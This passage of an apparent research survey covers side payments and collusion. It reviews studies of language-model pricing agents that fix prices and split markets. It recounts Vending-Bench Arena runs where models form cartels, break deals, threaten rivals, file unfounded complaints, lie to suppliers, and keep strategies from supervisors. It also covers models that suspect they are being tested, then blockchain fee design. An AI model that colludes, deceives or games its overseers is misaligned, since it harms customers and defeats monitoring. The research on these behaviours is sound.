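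The payments promised to an agent must cover what it could gain by breaking the agreement, and no agent may promise more than it would lose if the recipients broke it. In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Each agent can promise the other 0.4 for cooperating. The two payments cancel out when both cooperate, and neither agent gains by defecting. Both agents therefore cooperate, whereas under the one-sided policy above one of them always defected.

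In the first-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5, these conditions allow agent 1 to pay 0.5 to agent 2 for bidding zero and then win with a bid of zero, leaving the seller with nothing. But agent 1 would be left with 0.5, the same as without payments, so its owner would prefer the smaller payment of 0.25, even though the seller would then earn a little.

Liu and colleagues also give a procedure for games made up of interactions between pairs of agents. Agents can use it to learn both their actions and their payments from what they observe, so their owners would not have to work out a policy in advance or know each other's payoffs.

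The two conditions on these agreements cover only one change at a time, so an agent might still gain by withdrawing its promise and changing its action together. Liu and colleagues prove that in some two-player games, no set of such promises can make the best joint outcome fully stable. If a mediator offers each agent the payments and the agreed strategy as a single binding package, the agents can sustain the outcome with the highest total payoff in any finite game.

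## Language-model sellers that collude without paying

In the experiments below, AI agents sell competing products and cannot pay each other. Their prices therefore give an idea of how much collusion would remain if a regulator blocked every side payment.

### A market for testing pricing agents

Most of these experiments use the same simulated market. Each customer buys one unit from one of the sellers or buys nothing, and a cheaper product attracts more customers without taking the whole market. If seller i charges pᵢ, its share of the customers is

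qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)].

Each unit costs 1 to produce. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) put Q-learning agents in this market. The agents learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and both then returned to the high price. Training was slow, and counted as finished only once the agents' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Competitors could also easily exploit the trained algorithms, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use them.

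Language models do not need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed two GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit. Each agent received both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a machine, and nothing in the instructions suggested colluding.

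Fish and colleagues ran the market 42 times, for 300 periods each, using two versions of the instructions. One version reminded the agents not to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, and total profits came close to those of a monopolist. An owner could therefore cause more collusion with harmless-looking instructions.

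In their notes, the agents sometimes warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set prices again. The agent then chose substantially higher prices. In a 2026 update, they report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

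### Private messages and public prices

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent bought its stock at the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

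Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny.

The messages are clear evidence of collusion, and they show that agents can settle terms within a few rounds when they can talk. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs might also charge the same price under competition, and Anthropic does not report how far above 10 the prices were. The agents may also have agreed unusually easily because they were so alike. In other experiments, Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often made identical choices, even when they had many options.

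### Dividing products between sellers

Agents can also avoid competition by each selling a different product, much as the Texas dairies kept to their own school districts. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin et al., 2024) tested two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Each firm chose how much to produce of two products. One firm could make the first product for 40 and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The firms could not communicate. In all ten runs reported for this setting, each firm came to dominate the product it could make more cheaply.

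The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity produced. Under competition, the cheaper producer would make 46.7 units of a product and the other firm 26.7, giving a price of 63.33. Each firm would earn 1,444 per round from its two products. If each firm instead made only the product it could produce more cheaply, at 60 units, the price would rise to 70 and each would earn 1,800. Neither would owe the other a payment, because both would gain equally.

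The agents did not get that far. They often produced more than a monopolist would, and frequently settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. They had divided the market, but if both firms produced these quantities, the price would be 57.50, which is below the competitive price, so customers would benefit. Each firm would earn 1,438, slightly less than under competition.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

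High prices do not prove that sellers are enforcing a cartel through the threat of retaliation. A seller might also keep its price high because it has misjudged demand or never tried a lower price.

Tran and Yu (2026) present a test that separates these cases in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They copy a running market, including the agents' notes and all future random numbers, and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and they cut one seller's price to 1.63 in the copy. If the other seller charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which counts as a response of 1.00.

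Even without collusion, a seller that cares only about its current profit would respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 times as much. Tran and Yu therefore count a pair as enforcing a cartel only if the response is larger than this and the cut does not increase the profit of the seller that made it.

The table shows results from the pricing market. The profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Qwen3-0.6B is a small language model that Tran and Yu trained by reinforcement learning against different rivals, then paired with a copy of itself.

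| Sellers | Profit index | Response to a cut of 1 | Does cutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agents | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copied its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often undercut it | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, without further training | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

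The third and fourth pairs charge the same price, twice their cost, and earn the same profit. In the third pair, each agent had learned that undercutting leads to retaliation, but neither had learned to retaliate, so a seller that cut its price by 10% would go unpunished. In the fourth pair, each agent matches such a cut by the other, and the seller that cut first loses money. Even this enforcement is weak, because it appeared in only four of nine training runs and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

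In the study's second market, traders buy and sell an asset. A few traders know its true value, and each order they place moves the price against them, so a cartel would place smaller orders than competing traders. Q-learning agents traded less than the competitive amount, but a trader that placed larger orders earned more and was not punished. The agents had abandoned large orders after random price movements made those orders look bad. None of the untrained language models punished larger orders either, unless Tran and Yu told them to.

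GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine untrained pricing agents that punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Most of the others seemed to follow rules of thumb. In one comparison, multiplying every amount of money by ten changed how collusive the prices were for six of the seven agents, although it should have made no difference.

These results cast doubt on earlier evidence of enforcement. Fish and colleagues had found that their agents tended to lower prices after a rival did, which fits a pattern of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found the same response in an agent that considered only its current profit and so had no reason to punish. The two studies are still compatible on why prices stay high, because a seller that fears a price war may not cut its price even if no price war would follow.

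A side payment removes an incentive to cheat, but many of these agents seem not to detect that incentive. More capable agents might discover that small price cuts go unpunished, which could make payments useful. Tran and Yu trained only small models, and did not test the most capable models from companies other than OpenAI.

### How differences between sellers affect prices

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers one feature at a time. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and ran each combination ten times. They told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents to consider only the current period.

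| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent and one myopic agent | 1.62 | 10% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
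| A patient agent and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | 0% |

Differences in patience and information fit the incentive constraint. A myopic agent gives no weight to future losses, and an agent that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a cut. Suppose seller B detects a cut by seller A with probability ρ. Using the earlier symbols, A then needs a discount factor of at least

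δ ≥ (D − C)/[D − C + ρ(C − N)],

which rises as ρ falls. Differences in model size hardly affected the final price, although the two sellers took more than twice as long to settle.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows, but they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price in this market falls as sellers join, so the table gives that price for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

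| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

With three sellers, prices reached the monopoly level, and with four they were as far above the competitive price as with two. Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods, but they still charged 15% more than the competitive price.

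The fragility also depends on the model. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31 on average. Pairing a patient agent with a myopic one lowered the price to 2.00, and restricting one agent's data lowered it to 2.09. Both prices were still above the monopoly price of 1.92.

### Leaders and followers

Competing firms may also buy their agents from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four sellers in the same kind of market, using inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the agents could not communicate.

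When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because their average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and many customers bought nothing.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. In markets with two Gemini sellers and two DeepSeek sellers, the sellers captured 73% of the possible gain, three times as much as DeepSeek sellers alone. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest consistent opening price of any model, and stopped lowering its price while it was still high. In markets with one seller of each model, the sellers captured only 2%.

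The sellers that kept prices up profited less than the sellers that undercut them. In the Gemini and DeepSeek markets, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That small difference moved enough customers to give each DeepSeek seller 87% of the possible gain and each Gemini seller 59%. Once prices had settled, Gemini sellers cut their price after only 22% of new undercuts across all the markets they joined.

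*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in single runs between different models. One agent held a high price while the other undercut it and took the demand. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers back.

### Would the leader need a payment?

A follower could pay the leader for keeping prices high. Comparing how much of the possible gain each model's sellers captured can show whether such payments would help in Lee's markets. A negative figure means they earned less than under competition.

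| Two sellers of each model | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.25 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 0.26 | −0.48 |

In the first four combinations, every model earned more than under competition, so none needed compensation to benefit from the high prices. In the last two, the GPT sellers lost more than their partners gained, so no payment could have left everyone better off.

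The sellers that gained could have afforded to compensate those that lost only in the market with all four models, where the GPT seller lost 0.29 and the other three gained 0.37 between them. But a payment might not have changed how GPT sellers behaved. They lost money because their prices kept drifting, and their written plans contained no profit calculations.

A payment looks more useful when one seller is impatient. In one of Keppo and colleagues' runs, the patient agent settled at about 1.65 and the myopic agent at about 1.60. With 100 potential customers per period, the demand formula gives these profits:

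| | Patient agent | Myopic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observed prices (1.65 and 1.60) | 26.4 | 29.8 |
| Both charge 1.80 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Patient agent charges 1.80, myopic agent undercuts to 1.61 | 22.3 | 36.4 |

Both agents would earn more by charging 1.80, but the myopic agent could then gain 3.7 by undercutting. The patient agent could offer the myopic agent between 3.7 and 6.3 per period to keep its price at 1.80, and both would still be better off than at the observed prices. The payment would have to arrive in the same period, because a myopic agent gives no weight to later money.

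Unequal costs create a similar opportunity. Suppose one firm in Lin and colleagues' market can make both products for 40 and the other for 50.

| | Cheaper firm | Costlier firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2,178 | 711 |
| Each firm takes one product | 1,800 | 1,250 |

The lower-cost firm would now refuse to divide the market, because it would lose 378 per round. The higher-cost firm would gain 539, so it could pay the lower-cost firm enough to accept. Without payments, the firms might still partly divide the market by letting the lower-cost firm sell some of the second product too.

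### Telling agents not to collude

Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion to the prompts of two patient GPT-5-mini agents. The agents' average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Customers benefited, but the agents did not return to normal competition, since the new price was well below the competitive one.

A written prohibition had far less effect in a study by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026). *Institutional AI* used Lin and colleagues' two-product market, with agents based on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs. It compared no intervention, a written ban on collusion and market division, and public rules with penalties, with 90 runs for each condition. It scored collusion from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

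| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Public rules with penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Among pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with the written ban. The same model had followed a similar instruction when setting prices. Perhaps an agent that sets prices can easily work out that it should charge less, while an agent that specialises in its cheapest product may not classify specialising as collusion. The two instructions were also worded differently.

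### Public rules with penalties

Under the public rules, a program looked for signs of collusion in the firms' output, such as each firm concentrating on one product. It first issued a warning. It then fined repeat violators 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, before suspending them from the market. Firms could reduce their penalties by returning to more competitive behaviour. The program issued 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

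Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if its probability multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the example with reversed costs, dividing the market raises a firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800, a gain of 356. A 35% fine would cost the firm 630, so the chance of being fined would have to be at least 56%. With a 100% fine, the chance would have to be at least 20%.

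The rules changed the agents' behaviour, but the scores may exaggerate the benefit to customers. The scores measure how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each market is, which are also among the signs that trigger a fine. An agent could lower its score by making more of its second product, even if prices did not fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. The program monitored only production, so it would not have detected payments between firms.

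### Reviewing prices before they take effect

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested supervision of each pricing decision in a two-seller market. The supervisor recorded the decisions, asked the agent once to revise the price, or vetoed the price.

No method worked best for every model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's price down to the competitive level, while a request for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's price below it. GPT-5.4 mini's price stayed above the competitive level under all three methods. In its notes, the model treated the supervisor's limit as a maximum to stay just below.

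The agents' public explanations sometimes left out strategies that appeared in their private notes, and the notes did not always reveal the strategy either. A supervisor that relied on an agent's explanations could therefore miss collusion, and would do better to check the prices.

### When the reward stops

Collusion may continue after the reward for it stops. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work and had started to break a rule together because it earned a reward. After the agents learned that the reward had stopped, they kept breaking the rule in 56%, 100% and 97% of later episodes, depending on the model.

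Erasing both agents' memories stopped them from breaking the rule together in every case. Replacing only one agent was less effective, because the remaining agent and the newcomer often began breaking the rule together while the reward continued.

These agents were not sellers, and their reward came from the experimenter rather than from each other. Cahyono also tried two market settings, but new agents there did not compete, so the experiments could not show whether collusion persisted. Still, if payments had led sellers to collude, a regulator that blocked the payments might also need to reset the agents' memories.

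## Vending-Bench Arena: agents that can write, trade and send money

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which language models run rival vending machines. The models can also trade with each other, whereas the language-model sellers in the pricing experiments could not pay each other. Andon Labs built the simulation to compare how well models run a business and to see whether they misbehave without being asked to, not to study side payments.

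### The rules of the simulation

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version. Each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money from a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, orders stock by email and sets prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the game ends early if the model fails to pay this for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

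In the Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a small price cut can take most of a rival's sales. The agents can email each other under human pseudonyms. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models.

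Andon Labs says that agents in the Arena may "collaborate and trade". A company slide published by AI Engineer (2026) lists "send money" among an agent's general tools. Agents need this tool to pay suppliers, but the slide does not specify whether they can also use it to send money to rivals. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that they can. Agents have also sold each other stock, so they can at least pay each other for goods.

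Each model receives an individual score. Under the single-player instructions, only a model's bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing. Customers do not score the models, and a model loses no points for colluding.

### Cartels from February to June 2026

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised the first widely reported cartel. It recruited its three rivals (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the blog Claude World. It wrote afterwards that its "pricing coordination worked".

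GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in April without such tactics, according to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. He is quoted in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026).

Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, still fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models. In one case it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened sellers that left an agreement, telling one that the others had deeper reserves and would outlast it in a price war. When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, its usual reason was fear of punishment.

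Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported five Arena runs between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 still earned less than both rivals.

Andon Labs then compared the two Claude models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails that were about coordination was more than twice as large.

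### Eleven broken agreements in July

In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs. The agreements rarely lasted. Opus 5 broke 11, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement, a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. After the others accepted, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified for breaking the agreement, though GPT-5.6 Sol had broken it first. Management accepted complaints throughout the round but never acted on any.

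Opus 5 next suggested that each seller stock different products. It rejected another proposed minimum price because the agreement might violate the Sherman Act, although American law treats dividing a market between competitors just as severely. It also offered its rivals a truce while planning to keep undercutting them on the products with the highest margins. It abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 but said nothing about this for a week, and Kimi K3 continued to face low prices from both competitors.

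### September: trade without cartels

In the next round, by contrast, none of the models colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four games between these three models. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. All three models lied to suppliers, however.

Being able to trade with rivals was therefore not enough to produce a cartel. The choice of model mattered more, and Anthropic's next Opus model, which followed within about two months, behaved quite differently from Opus 5.

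The cartels also brought the sellers no obvious benefit. The table compares each model's average balance when it ran the only machine with its balance in the Arena. One would expect lower balances in the Arena in both rounds, because sellers at the same location share customers.

| Model | Arena round | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July, with cartels | $11,182 | About $7,000 | 37% |
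| GPT-5.6 Sol | July, with cartels | $9,619 | About $7,400 | 23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September, no cartels | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | September, no cartels | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September, no cartels | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |

Kimi K3 finished the July round with about $3,200. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol kept no larger a share of their solo profits than the September sellers did, which suggests that the July cartels did not work well. However, the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to measure what collusion was worth. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both mistakenly present Opus 5's solo balance of $11,182 as its balance against rivals.

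### Cheap stock in return for high prices

Opus 5 made the clearest offer of a side payment. Without instruction, it set up as a wholesaler and offered its rivals discounts on stock if they charged the retail prices it wanted. It threatened a price war if they refused. The discount would be a payment in kind, much like the citric acid producers' purchases from each other, except that the goods would go to the seller Opus 5 wanted to influence. Neither Inc. Russia nor TechFeed reports whether any rival accepted.

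Other models used trade to gain power over a rival without paying it. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Claude model, used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The threat of losing those supplies works like the withdrawal of model access in the earlier example with agents A and B.

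When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 exploited the shortage by selling it KitKats and Snickers at a large markup, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* and Claude World describe. Opus 4.6 had also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers. Here the money went to the cartel's organiser, and GPT-5.2 paid because it needed something to sell.

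None of these exchanges shows an agent giving or lending a rival money to keep its price up. The Arena is therefore evidence that models will think of paying in kind, but not that such a payment has ever sustained a cartel.

### Why the agreements broke

The incentive constraint helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so quickly. Suppose customers buy 30 drinks a day (an invented figure) and split equally among sellers charging the same price. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns C = 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 serves everyone and earns D = 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 that day, $12.70 more than at $2.15.

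Only the final balance counts, so money earned late in the year is worth as much as money earned early. The number of days left, T, therefore takes the place of the discount factor. If the others would otherwise keep to the agreement until the end, so should a seller whenever

T ≥ (D − C)/(C − N),

where N is what it would earn per day after cheating.

If the others responded by cutting their prices to cost, N would be zero, and cheating would not pay until the last two days of the year. But Opus 5 only matched the new price. With all three at $2.14, each earns $6.40 a day, 10 cents less than before. At that rate, GPT-5.6 Sol would take 127 days to lose what it had gained in one day. In practice, though, one price cut can lead to many more. Fable 5 once proposed fixing prices because it and a rival were losing money in "penny wars".

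Management ignored complaints, so no outside penalty made up for this weak response. A seller that broke a promise lost only its rivals' trust, and Opus 5 could apparently regain that trust often enough to break 11 agreements.

The fixed final date also gives every seller a reason to undercut on the last day, when there is no later business to lose. Sellers that foresee this have no reason to hold their prices the day before either, and the same reasoning extends back to the start of the year. But GPT-5.6 Sol broke its first agreement as soon as the others had accepted it, so the approaching end of the game was probably not the main reason.

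An agent that wanted to finish first would have even less reason to cooperate. Dagens describes the agents' mission as making a profit and outperforming the competition, whereas Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance. With two sellers, high prices raise both balances and leave the gap unchanged, so sellers that care only about rank gain nothing from a cartel. With three, two could still collude to pull ahead of the third. Each dollar an agent pays a rival also narrows its lead over that rival by two dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol finished the July round about $400 ahead of Opus 5, so paying Opus 5 about $200 would have wiped out that lead.

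### What a deposit or staged payment would change

If each seller had deposited $13 with a neutral third party before the agreement began, and would forfeit it by undercutting the others, cheating would cost slightly more than the $12.70 it brings in. This would be true even on the last day, so expecting others to cheat then would no longer be a reason to cheat earlier. The deposit is small compared with each agent's starting $500, but it would have to grow with sales volume.

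A conditional discount spreads the payment over time. Suppose Opus 5 buys drinks in bulk for $1.20 and sells them to a rival for $1.30, while the rival's other suppliers charge $1.50. If the rival sells ten drinks a day, it saves $2 a day and loses that saving as soon as it undercuts Opus 5.

| What happens to a seller that undercuts | Its loss | Days that must remain for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|
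| The others match its price of $2.14 | $0.10 a day | 127 |
| The others match its price and it loses its discount | $2.10 a day | 7 |
| The others cut their prices to cost | $6.50 a day | 2 |
| It forfeits its deposit | $13 at once | None |

The discount makes cheating much less attractive without costing Opus 5 anything, since it earns 10 cents on every drink it supplies. Paying the rival $2 in cash each evening would have the same effect on the rival but would reduce Opus 5's profit. Cash has an advantage near the end of the year, when newly delivered stock may go unsold and add nothing to the final balance.

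Both forms of staged payment restrain the recipient but not the payer. Opus 5 could supply a rival cheaply and still undercut it, and the rival might keep buying because it had no better supplier. This is a serious weakness given how Opus 5 behaved. Also, if all three sellers have the same temptation, payments between them cancel out, so they need a penalty that applies to each of them.

Deposits would provide that penalty, but only if the sellers could find someone to hold the money. A rival holding a deposit could keep it on the last day and claim that the depositor had cheated. The simulated management had shown no interest in enforcing agreements. Outside the simulation, an escrow service or a program on a blockchain could hold the deposits.

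### How to test the effect of transfers directly

Arena agents can always trade, so these rounds cannot show whether the cartels needed to trade. Agranov and Yariv tested human bidders with and without transfers. Tewolde and colleagues did the same for language models, but their games had no customers who could be harmed.

A version of the Arena could combine the two approaches. The same models would play three variants of the game: one with email only, one in which they could also trade stock, and one in which they could also send each other money. All three would have to let agents pay their suppliers. If prices rose only when agents could send each other money, that would suggest payments sustain collusion. If prices rose as much when agents could trade stock but not send money, blocking payments between agents would achieve little.

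The choice of model would matter, because Opus 5 joined or proposed a cartel in every run, so payments could not make it do so more often, while Opus 5.5 never colluded. For models like Opus 5, measuring how long agreements last and what customers pay would be more informative than measuring how often they collude.

For a model that colludes some of the time, a little over 20 runs of each variant would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in cartels from a third of runs to three-quarters, at the usual 5% significance level. Andon Labs puts the cost of a single-player year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $476 for Opus 5.5. If a year in the Arena costs as much per model as a year alone, the whole experiment, with three sellers in each run, would cost about $21,000 with GPT-6 Sol or $94,000 with Opus 5.5.

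The models' awareness of being tested would complicate the results. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it later in the same run. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked 12th in the single-player version, remembered details from the paper describing the benchmark and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Models that doubt their customers are real may collude more than they would in an actual market, or less if they think someone is watching. Comparing variants of the same simulation would remove much of this problem, unless the models took the payment tool itself as a hint about what the experimenters wanted to see.

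## Blockchain fee markets: rules for participants who pay outside the system

The sellers in the Arena had nobody neutral to hold a deposit, but on a blockchain a program can hold it. No platform can stop two blockchain participants from paying each other. Researchers who design auctions for blockchains therefore accept that outside payments will happen, and look for rules under which participants gain nothing from them.

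The auctions sell space on the blockchain. Most of this research considers deals between a bidder and the party running the auction, whereas members of a bidding ring make deals with each other.

### How a transaction gets onto the blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and extend one block of transactions at a time. Ethereum, one of the largest, adds a block about every 12 seconds. Users submit transactions, such as payments or trades, to a public pool. For each block, one participant, the block producer (or "miner" in many papers), decides which transactions to include and in what order. A block has limited room, so users offer fees to have their transactions included.

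Ethereum at first used a first-price auction, as Bitcoin still does. The block producer normally took the highest offers and kept the money, so users had to guess what others would bid. A reform called EIP-1559 replaced this with a posted price, the base fee, plus an optional tip. Roughgarden (2020) analysed the proposal in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* before Ethereum adopted it.

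Users must pay the base fee on every transaction in a block. The protocol calculates this fee from earlier blocks. It rises by 12.5% after a block of the maximum size, falls by 12.5% after an empty one and stays the same after a block that is half full. The producer keeps the tips, but the protocol burns, or destroys, the base fee. A user who pays a base fee of 100 and a tip of 4 spends 104, of which the producer gets 4. Burning the base fee benefits everyone who holds Ethereum's currency by making the remaining coins more valuable.

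### Why Ethereum burns the base fee

If the base fee is 10, the rules keep out a user who would pay at most 5, even when the block has room and including the transaction costs the producer nothing. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, describe a private deal that gets around such a price, in which the user pays the posted 10 and the seller returns 6. Whether the deal works depends on who receives the fee.

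| | Producer keeps the fee | Protocol burns the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the transaction to the user | 5 | 5 |
| Fee the user pays | 10 | 10 |
| Refund from the producer | 6 | 6 |
| User's gain | 1 | 1 |
| Producer's gain | 4 | −6 |
| Joint gain | 5 | −5 |

When the protocol burns the fee, no other refund would make the deal worthwhile, because the pair would still lose 10 to get something worth 5.

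Roughgarden shows that a base fee paid to the producer has the same effect as no base fee, since the producer can refund any part of it. Burning half the fee has the same effect as charging half the fee and burning all of it. With half the fee burned, the pair in the example would just break even, and any user with a value above 5 could profit from a deal.

Burning part of users' bids does not work either. Suppose Ethereum had kept its first-price auction and burned half of each bid. A user who would have bid 8 could bid zero and pay the producer 6 privately. The producer would earn 6 instead of 4, the user would save 2 and the protocol would burn nothing. The base fee avoids this problem because it depends only on earlier blocks, so nobody can reduce it by changing a bid in the current one.

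### A test for private deals

Roughgarden calls such a deal an off-chain agreement. It specifies what each user will bid publicly and what each will pay the producer outside the system. Payments within the group cancel out, so for transactions of equal size the group's joint payoff is

Σ (v − q − μ),

where the sum covers the included transactions, v is a transaction's value to its user, q is the amount burned and μ is the producer's cost of including it. A fee rule resists off-chain agreements if the producer and users can always do equally well through public bids alone.

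EIP-1559 passes this test. If users bid their true values, a producer maximizing its income from tips picks the transactions with the largest total of v − q − μ. That total is the group's joint payoff, so no private deal can improve on it.

A good fee rule should also give each user a reason to bid truthfully and the producer a reason to follow the rules, for example by not inserting fake bids. EIP-1559 meets both conditions as long as the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee. When there isn't enough room, users compete through tips and have to guess each other's bids again. *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) reports that 2.3% of Ethereum's blocks were full between 1 January and 5 February 2024.

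Fixing the tip would restore truthful bidding but encourage private deals. Suppose two users value the last place in a block at 12 and 30, the base fee is 10, and the producer happens to pick the first user. The second user could privately pay the producer 5 for the place and still gain 15.

### Chung and Shi's impossibility result

Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, prove that no useful rule can escape this conflict. They assume that a block has room for only a finite number of transactions and that a single number describes what inclusion is worth to each user. They then require two things of the rule:

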